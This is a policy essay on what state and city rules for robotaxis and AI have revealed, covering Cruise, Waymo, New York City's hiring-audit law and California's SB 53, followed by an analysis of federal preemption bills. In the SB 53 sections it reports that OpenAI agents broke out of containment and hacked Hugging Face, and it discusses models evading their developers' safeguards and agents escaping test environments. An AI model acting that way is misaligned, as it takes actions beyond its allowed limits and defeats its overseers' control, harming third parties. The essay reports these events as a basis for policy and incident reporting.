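The crash is weaker evidence about the two states' rules. The safety board named Arizona's insufficient oversight as one of several contributing factors, but a permit like California's might not have prevented the death. California relied mostly on trained drivers, insurance and reports, and its officials did not examine the software. Uber obtained that permit in March 2017, a year before the crash. The episode shows more clearly that a company can choose where it tests, so the firms that test in a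 lenient state may differ from those that accept a strict state's rules.

#### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

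The DMV said Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. It then recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

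Nobody could have found this fault by watching the crash rate, because the situation was so unusual. The rate was also unknown, because Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate it. The IIHS study counted 41 reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars from 2021 to 2024. That would be 8.2 crashes per million miles if the cars drove 5 million miles, but 2.7, close to the human rate in San Francisco, if they drove 15 million.

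The Cruise case shows how much local evidence depends on honest reporting. A state that receives only the company's summary of a crash may draw the wrong conclusion from it. California found out what had happened because officials could demand the complete recording and another agency already knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

#### School buses in Austin

Drivers in every US state generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus whose lights were flashing, and NHTSA began an investigation. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). A software fault could make a car stop or slow down for the bus and then drive past it.

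Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating all the affected cars on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. But the violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked in 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026.

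The majority of the violations came after the update, so it clearly did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo's total driverless mileage in Austin nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, from 10.7 million to 21.1 million miles. If the cars met three times as many stopped buses after the update as before it, and the update halved the chance of a violation at each, 60% of the violations would still come after the update. NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Mileage is only a rough guide to that number, since buses do not run their usual routes in summer.

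Austin's schools found the violations because they kept a record of vehicles that passed their buses. A crash database would have missed most of them, since the cars usually hit nobody. The local rollout therefore produced useful evidence about Waymo's software, but not because Texas had an unusual rule. That evidence is now influencing NHTSA's planned standards for driving software. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the effort follows failures around school buses and construction zones, and the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants the standards finished by the end of President Trump's term.

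### Learning about the rule

Researchers can assess a driverless vehicle's safety by comparing it with human drivers on the same streets, but assessing a rule's effect on safety requires estimating how the same company's cars would have performed without it. California and Arizona offer the best opportunity in the United States to do this, because Waymo has driven more than 80 million miles in both the San Francisco area and Phoenix under very different permit systems.

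The results do not favour either state. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% higher in San Francisco, but the 95% interval runs from 19% lower to 73% higher. San Francisco's streets are also probably harder to drive on. An obvious correction is to compare each fleet with local human drivers, but the answer then depends on whose human figures one uses:

| Source | Phoenix: injury crashes compared with human drivers | San Francisco: injury crashes compared with human drivers |
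|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 71% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 81% fewer | 76% fewer |

The cars do better under California's strict rules when measured against Waymo's benchmark, but slightly better under Arizona's lenient rules when measured against the IIHS benchmark. A legislator could cite either result as proof that a permit system works or fails, but neither would be good evidence.

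More miles would narrow the intervals but would not remove spillover between states. If a Californian inspection leads Waymo to improve its software, the cars in Phoenix probably get the improvement too. Comparing the two states would then show no effect, even though California's rule had benefited both. In the November 2026 freeway ban, for example, Waymo stopped using freeways in both places. A fault that Arizona's rules fail to catch could likewise appear in California.

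State comparisons should work better for matters that a company handles locally, such as how quickly it moves a car out of a fire crew's way. California introduced new requirements for this in July 2026. Suppose driverless cars there blocked emergency crews eight times per million miles before the change and five times after it, while the rate in Texas fell from seven to six over the same period. California's rate fell by three and Texas's by one, so the rule's estimated effect is two fewer blockages per million miles. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for lasting differences between the states and for improvements that occur in both, but it would underestimate the effect if the company also adopted California's procedures in Texas.

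Nobody can do this calculation properly yet, because Texas and Arizona do not collect routine reports of blocked emergency crews. They could ask for the same reports as California, along with the miles driven each month, without adopting any of its permit rules. The counts are useful as a baseline only if they start before a state changes its rules.

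## What state and city AI laws have taught so far

Researchers can count crash reports from driverless cars, but most AI laws cover hiring decisions, conversations and company procedures that the public never sees. People can learn from such a law only if somebody measures something that could reveal a failure.

| Law or scheme | What somebody measures | Who measures it | Could it reveal a failure? |
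|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Posted audits and notices; the city's enforcement | Outside researchers and the state comptroller | Weak enforcement, yes; more or less discrimination, no |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; confidential incident reports | Developers, watchdogs and state officials | Broken promises, yes; most near misses, no |
| Utah and Texas trials | How the products on trial perform | Mostly the companies taking part | Faulty products, if companies report honestly; needless rules, rarely |
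| California's companion-chatbot law | Referrals to crisis services, reported from 2027 | The companies | Hardly |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Nothing, because it never took effect | Nobody | No |

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies have used a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

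*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined the law's first months. In autumn 2023, 155 students posed as job seekers and looked up 391 employers, which the researchers had drawn mainly from firms that recruit Cornell University graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

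Finding 14 audits among 267 employers does not mean that about 95% of them were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes them and don't have to tell anyone what they decided, so nobody knows how many used covered tools. If 20 did, 14 audits would mean 70% compliance, but if 200 did, it would mean 7%.

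Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. It was obeying the law, but a student looking for an audit would have found none, just as at a company that ignored the law.

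#### What the posted audits leave out

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers also had a reason to hide bad results, since a low ratio could help somebody sue them for discrimination. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. Some employers had replaced each old audit with the new one, erasing the record needed to see a trend. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on civil rights, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

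The audits also leave out applicants who do not state their sex or race. In the example above, adding 50 such applicants, ten of whom advance, would lower the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.67 if all 50 were women and raise it to 1 if all were men. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

Combining jobs can hide a problem too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different positions and even different employers. In this invented example, women do worse in both jobs, but the combined figures look almost equal because more women applied for the job that was easier to get:

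| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 44 of 100 (44%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.95 |

#### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026). The number may be low partly because some complaints never reached the department. The auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them didn't get through to the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

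The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, which may involve fewer than 17 companies because one company can have several. Timko and Schmidt, whose consulting firm offers such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 came from lists of companies known to have published audits. The sample wasn't typical of employers, since it left out those that had posted nothing.

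The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to see any because it had received only two complaints and a helpline had misdirected callers. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations that nobody had complained about, the two steps that would have revealed the most about how many employers were breaking the law.

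That may change under the department's current commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, has a new research division, and is taking an interest in automated decisions.

The comptroller's audit is good evidence that the city enforced its law badly. It is unknown whether the law reduced discrimination, because the city did not collect impact ratios from before the law took effect, and the later ones come only from employers that chose to post them.

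### California's frontier-model law

SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose those practices and gives officials some power to check them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that one aim of the law is to produce evidence for later laws. Some of them also worked on the state report that first proposed this approach, so they are not neutral judges of it.

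OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published some version of a safety framework before California's SB 53 took effect, so the documents alone are not evidence that the law worked. Under SB 53, the state can now seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework.

Publication also lets outsiders check whether companies keep their commitments. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation is not a finding by a regulator or court, but it is specific enough for one to check.

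#### Incident reports

Critical safety incidents are harder for outsiders to follow. Developers report them to the California Office of Emergency Services, giving the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). These reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

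The office's first report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will present the incidents the office has reviewed in combined and anonymised form, so readers should not expect to learn which developer had which incident or how often its models were in use. The report will also not cover events that fell below the reporting threshold.

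One such event has already happened. OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four kinds of reportable incident:

- tampering with a model that causes serious harm
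- a catastrophic risk that comes true
- loss of control that causes injury or major property damage
- a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards

The statute counts evasion like that in the last case only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The first official report could therefore list no incidents even if something alarming had happened.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader 2024 bill instead of vetoing it. The hack exposes a gap in SB 53's definitions. It is weaker evidence for the broader bill, since nobody knows whether that bill would have prevented the hack.

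The state pursued OpenAI anyway. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta sued the company in November, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and calling it a public nuisance. States could bring claims of deception and nuisance long before they had frontier-model laws, so a win on those claims would be little evidence that SB 53 works.

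### Supervised trials in Utah and Texas

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company can ask it for an agreement that relaxes certain rules or penalties while the company tests a product. The first agreement was for ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot meant for teenagers in schools. A few months later, Utah passed its 2025 law on mental health chatbots, drawing on the office's work. The office had consulted people in the field, which can improve how a law is written, but it was too early to know whether the chatbot helped students.

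In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for some chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors would first review 250 renewals in each class of drug.

If doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, 100,000 later renewals would contain about 1,200 serious mistakes. Utah could learn much more if doctors kept checking a random sample of the AI's renewals, mixed with renewals written by people, without knowing which were which.

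Texas has a newer scheme under HB 149, which took effect in January 2026. It lets an approved company test an AI system for up to 36 months without some of the licences or permissions it would otherwise need. The law's bans on uses such as intentional discrimination still apply. Companies send quarterly reports on performance, risks and user feedback to the state's Department of Information Resources, which reports to the legislature each year.

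These schemes, often called sandboxes, are better at testing products than rules. Suppose ten companies run trials without a licence and nobody is hurt. The licence may be unnecessary, or the companies may have been unusually careful because they volunteered for supervision. To find out which, officials would need results from similar companies that followed the ordinary rule. They would also have to check the companies' reports, since a company that wants its exemption extended has a reason to play down problems.

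### Companion and therapy chatbots

States have passed many laws on companion chatbots but have made few plans to evaluate those laws. California's law is a partial exception. From July 2027, it requires companies to report each year how many times their chatbots referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If it doubles, the chatbot may have twice as many users, its software may have become better at detecting suicidal messages, or more of its users may be in danger. The chatbot may also be sending crisis hotline numbers to people who were quoting song lyrics. The state could distinguish between these explanations by also asking for the number of users and having clinicians review a random sample of conversations with the names removed.

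Illinois's ban on AI therapy does not require anyone to check whether the people it affected found a human therapist, turned to a general chatbot or went without help. Because the ban took effect at once, researchers could not survey users beforehand. The Dartmouth trial of a therapy chatbot did not test the effects of a law. A state considering a similar ban could first survey users of these apps, in its own state and in a neighbouring one without a ban, and survey the same people again six months later.

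### Colorado's rewrite

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI act on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No employer had yet filed an impact assessment or sent a rejected applicant a notice under the original act, so nobody could measure what compliance cost or how many unfair decisions the act prevented.

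Colorado's politicians still learned which duties companies would fight hardest and what could pass the legislature twice. That has some value, since a law can't protect people if nobody will defend it. Supporters of the rewrite can also argue that it is better to fix a bad law before businesses spend money on it. But Colorado never tested the estimate that the act would lead to about 40,000 fewer jobs, or the prediction by the act's supporters that it would reduce discrimination.

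The privacy group EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Dropping impact assessments also removed a record that could have helped researchers study the new law. Colorado can still make up for some of this loss by asking a sample of employers how many applicants they rejected before the new act starts on 1 January 2027, and how many of those rejections they later reversed. Researchers would need those numbers as a baseline to tell whether the new right to human review changes many decisions.

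### Whether Congress can learn from the states

Congress has borrowed wording from state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 closely followed California, New York and Illinois on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. This doesn't show that the state laws work, since legislators can copy a law that doesn't. Singer and colleagues claim only that California's experiment can supply real-world evidence for federal policy. The European Union also regulates the most capable AI models, so the states are not the only models for Congress, although people who defend state laws often describe them as the only working ones.

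Critics who say that comparing states reveals little, because AI's harms cross borders, are largely right about frontier models. Any extra care SB 53 prompts at OpenAI benefits users in every state, much as a Waymo software fix does. Their argument is weaker for hiring, because the employer and most applicants are usually in one area and officials can count who gets an interview.

Congress can also learn from a single state or city. New York City's experience shows that a disclosure law needs a way to identify who is covered, and the Hugging Face hack showed that a threshold based on harm can miss an alarming event. The June draft would have required developers to report even when no actual harm had occurred, so it might have covered the hack. But it left out models that deceive their developers, which the state laws include. These lessons can help Congress write a clearer law, but they are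 not evidence that such a law makes anyone safer.

### Cheap ways to learn more from the next laws

The simplest way to fix New York City's law would be to require every employer above a certain size to file a one-line statement each year saying whether it uses an automated hiring tool and whether it thinks the law covers it. Some would answer wrongly, but researchers would have a count of employers using these tools against which to measure compliance, and inspectors would have a statement to check.

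States could agree on what counts as a frontier-model incident. California, New York and Illinois, whose laws AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, could accept one form with a shared case number so that nobody counts the same event three times. The form should have a separate category for near misses, such as an agent that escapes its test environment without injuring anybody. It should also record how much the model was used, so that incident rates can be calculated, just as mileage allows for a robotaxi fleet. Developers may worry that reporting more near misses will make them look reckless, so states could keep those reports confidential and penalise only the failure to file them.

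Staggered start dates would help measure the effects of laws that cover many companies. A state could randomly choose half of its large employers to begin offering human review in January and have the rest begin in July. Both groups would report the share of rejections they reverse, starting in January. Suppose employers in both groups used to reverse 1% of rejections. If the first group's rate rises to 3% by June while the second's stays at 1%, the rule has probably added two percentage points. The second group's rate should rise after July.

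The drawback is that some applicants would wait six months longer for protection. Employers that share a software supplier should also start together, because a change the supplier makes for one group could reach the other. This method would not work for frontier models, since there are too few developers to divide at random. Researchers can learn little from New York's law starting a year after California's, because both laws cover mostly the same companies.

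Researchers also need access to the records. Gerchick and colleagues recommend central archives that keep old audits and use a standard format. Such archives would have saved them much of their search. California's incident reports are more sensitive, because a detailed account of an attack could help somebody repeat it. The legislature could let approved researchers read the reports in a secure setting and have officials check any findings for dangerous details before publication. Those officials should not be able to block a finding only because it embarrasses the state or a developer.

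## Deciding which rules should be national

One argument for a single national law on frontier models is that states learn little from separate laws covering the same few companies. Congress could create one by preempting the state laws. Politicians' proposals since 2025 have ranged from suspending almost all state AI laws to setting a federal minimum that states may exceed. Both are called preemption, so a proposal's exact wording matters. Congress has enacted none of these proposals.

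### How to read a preemption clause

A clause that displaces hundreds of state laws may be only a sentence long. Six questions help to establish what it does:

| Question | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which subjects does it cover? | Courts may read a broad phrase broadly | A 1978 law displaces state rules "related to" airline prices, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that this stopped states from policing fare advertisements |
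| Is it a floor or a ceiling? | Floor preemption displaces only weaker state rules; ceiling preemption displaces stricter ones too | Federal health-privacy rules are a floor; federal vehicle standards are also a ceiling |
| What replaces the state rule? | Without a federal duty, nobody regulates the subject | A moratorium suspends state rules and puts nothing in their place |
| What does the savings clause keep? | It lists the state laws that survive | Many savings clauses keep general laws on fraud and injury |
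| When does it expire? | States get their power back if Congress does nothing | One 2026 draft would have lasted three years |
| Who decides disputes? | Courts are slow; an agency may be quicker but less independent | The Environmental Protection Agency rules on California's requests to set stricter car-emission standards |

A savings clause can protect less than it appears to. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the car should have had an airbag. Federal vehicle law had a savings clause, which said that meeting a federal standard did not excuse a manufacturer from ordinary injury claims. The Supreme Court still rejected the suit 5–4, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. A state claim that effectively required airbags would have removed that choice.

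An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a national rule will end, either. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

The US Constitution places itself, federal laws and treaties above state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It binds other people only if the Constitution or Congress gave the president the power to bind them.

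The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that American states violated a treaty by not telling 51 Mexican nationals that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply with the ruling, and Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas because Congress had passed no law making the ruling binding in American courts, and the president could not make it binding on his own.

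Federal agencies can displace state law through regulations, but only within the powers that Congress has given them. A presidential order to preempt state AI laws does not expand those powers. Grant conditions have a similar limit. Congress can attach clear and relevant conditions to the money it gives to states, as when it tied highway funds to a drinking age of 21, but an agency has a much weaker legal basis for adding a condition that Congress never authorised.

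### Constitutional arguments against state AI laws

A president who wants to remove a state AI law without Congress therefore needs a court to strike it down. Opponents of these laws rely mainly on four arguments.

The first is implied preemption, in which a federal law without a preemption clause still displaces state laws that conflict with it or that enter a field Congress has reserved for itself. But Congress has passed so little on AI that it has not obviously reserved any field, and there are few federal goals for state laws to obstruct. In its proposed statement on Colorado, the FTC tries to get around this by relying on the general federal ban on deception. Older federal laws sometimes cover AI too. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to remove election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites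 from liability for what users post.

Another argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. AI companies argue that a California rule on training a model in effect governs the whole country.

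The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, and nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. The producers also argued that the law's burden on trade outweighed its benefits to Californians. They lost that point five to four, and the justices in the majority gave different reasons. Six justices would still let courts weigh burdens against benefits in some such cases.

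An AI company could use that opening if it showed that a rule imposed a heavy burden and had little local benefit. This would be easier to show for a rule on training than for one on notices, because a company can write a separate notice for California but cannot afford to train a second frontier model for it. SB 53, however, mostly requires documents and reports, and it treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike.

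The free-speech argument depends on what the law makes a company do. States can generally require a business to disclose plain facts about its product. Courts are more sceptical when a state forces a company to express a disputed opinion or change what it publishes. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech. If they do, a law that changes those answers is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than one that requires an incident report.

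Finally, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection stops states from treating people differently by race without an exceptionally strong reason. Opponents can use it to challenge a law that pressures companies to adjust decisions by race, but not a law on safety frameworks.

### The proposals, from 2025 to November 2026

#### The failed moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI-specific law for ten years. It exempted general laws that treated AI like other technology, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The Senate tried a softer version that tied the pause to broadband funding, then voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the question of who should govern AI had by then become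 central to practical policymaking.

#### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to achieve some of the same things without Congress. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that the department considered onerous, and to withhold part of the funding in a $42 billion broadband programme from states that had them. It told federal agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants, and asked White House staff to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

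The order could still influence states that need the money or fear a lawsuit. But six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that states were increasingly passing the laws Trump had warned them against. The new laws were narrower than earlier bills, several of which governors had vetoed as too hard on the industry. The order may have made states more cautious, although some of the vetoes came before it.

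#### The White House framework of March 2026

The White House issued the draft law as recommendations to Congress. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, from burdening the use of AI for things that would be legal without it, and from punishing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children, their control over where data centres are built, and their rules on how state agencies use AI. The recommendations had no legal force, but their distinction between developing a model and using it reappeared in later bills.

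#### xAI v. Weiser

In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the state's 2024 AI act. The company argued on free-speech grounds that the act would force it to change Grok's output, and also that the act regulated conduct outside Colorado. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, arguing that the act violated equal protection by forbidding some unequal treatment by race while approving other kinds. It pointed to the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which did not cover AI that a company used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

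Weiser agreed to hold off on enforcement, and the legislature replaced the act in May before the court had ruled on these arguments. The exemption was a real weakness, but the replacement also removed the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, so the case has shown how the federal government will argue without settling whether it will win.

#### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Section 121 would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes everything the developer does to the model before deployment, from setting training goals to deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

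Section 121 covers far more models than the draft's safety duties do. Those duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. Section 121 covers any AI model, including a small one that a hospital trains to read X-rays. A state could not make rules specifically for developing the X-ray model, even though the draft's safety duties would not apply to it.

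States would keep general laws, ordinary injury claims, and rules on how companies deploy and use AI. The preemption and the draft's requirement for independent audits would both end after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed some of the state laws the draft would preempt. The list includes California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's law on marking AI-generated content. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than no law.

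#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. Section 9 of the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), says that no state may adopt or enforce a law "that imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

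- **Transparency:** what developers must disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them
- **Auditing:** outside checks of how developers manage those risks
- **Incident reporting:** reports to governments about safety or security incidents

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a frontier model. California's training-data law does not address that kind of risk, so it would probably remain in force under this bill, although the June draft would have displaced it. Most rules on hiring and companion chatbots would probably remain in force too. The savings clause preserves general laws, rules for deployers and users, laws that protect children, and rules on state agencies' own AI.

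Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases. The preemption is narrower in subject but not in duration, because section 9 has no expiry date.

The word "new" in the bill could be read in two ways. If it means duties that states create after the bill passes, California could keep enforcing SB 53, but if it means duties beyond the federal ones, California could at most keep a copy of the federal rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which suggests the second meaning. A judge might give the summary little weight, though, and the bill names no agency to settle the question. Congress could avoid years of litigation by deleting or defining the word.

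Oddly, the clause stops states from requiring a developer to describe, audit or report a catastrophic risk, but it does not clearly stop them from banning the release of a dangerous model, because a ban isn't a disclosure, an audit or a report. Developers would argue that a state ban interferes with the bill's system of emergency orders, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model nationwide. A court might accept that, as the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about the airbag choice in *Geier*.

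Timing is a simpler problem. Section 9 sets no later start date, so its preemption would take effect when the president signed the bill, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework and arrange an audit. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, SB 53's duty to publish a framework could lapse that day, and no federal duty would replace it until 1 July 2028. Congress could fix this by delaying the preemption until the federal duties begin.

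#### The autumn proposals

In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger rules later. A federal law that is hard to improve is especially concerning if it also displaces state laws.

Two proposals in November, one from Trahan and the other called the SAFE AI Act, would leave stricter state laws in place. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, with fines and emergency powers. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI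 Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy said it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

Like the SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 9925 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before January 2027.

### One California duty under each text

The proposals would treat SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents very differently:

| Text | Could California still require the report? | Why |
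|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, House version (May 2025) | No, for ten years | It suspended AI-specific state rules and required no federal report |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Yes | Federal officials could sue, but only a court could strike the duty down |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Yes, unless Congress acted on it | It only makes recommendations |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Partly | The ban covers a model's development, and states keep control over what happens after deployment |
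| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Probably not | Incident reporting is one of its three subjects, and a federal report takes its place |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | Yes, where California is stricter | It is a floor |

The June draft would still let California require reports of incidents that happen after deployment, but not reports that concern development. For example, the state could require a report if an AI agent deleted a customer's files after its release, but not if the agent escaped from a test environment before release.

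A model that only the developer's staff use is harder to classify. Section 121 defines a model as deployed once the developer makes it "available for use", without specifying to whom. On one reading, California would lose its reports about internal models, which are the hardest for outsiders to observe.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. California would lose control over what companies must report, but its attorney general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, instead of SB 53's $1 million per violation. The state's protections for employees who raise safety concerns would probably survive, since they fall outside the three subjects.

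A federal floor would apply to each deadline separately. If Congress required a report within 72 hours, a developer would have to meet that deadline even though California allows 15 days for ordinary incidents. California's 24-hour limit for emergencies would still apply because it is stricter.

### The case for national rules

Obernolte and Trahan argue in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) for a national framework that protects Americans, supports innovation and keeps the United States in the lead. Their argument is a good one for frontier models, because a developer trains one model for everybody and a cyberattack that the model makes possible could hit any state. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign attackers, and it can order a company to stop everywhere at once.

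A related democratic argument is that people in Ohio who are affected by a Californian rule can vote for Congress but not for California's legislature. This supports action by Congress but not any particular level of strictness, and it is less persuasive as a case for a moratorium that blocks California's rule without replacing it.

The complaint about conflicting state laws is weaker because the main frontier AI laws are compatible and their paperwork costs large developers little. National rules could still spare developers duplicate filings and settle definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that states and countries broadly agree on frontier regulation but differ on key definitions and scope, details that have often delayed legislation.

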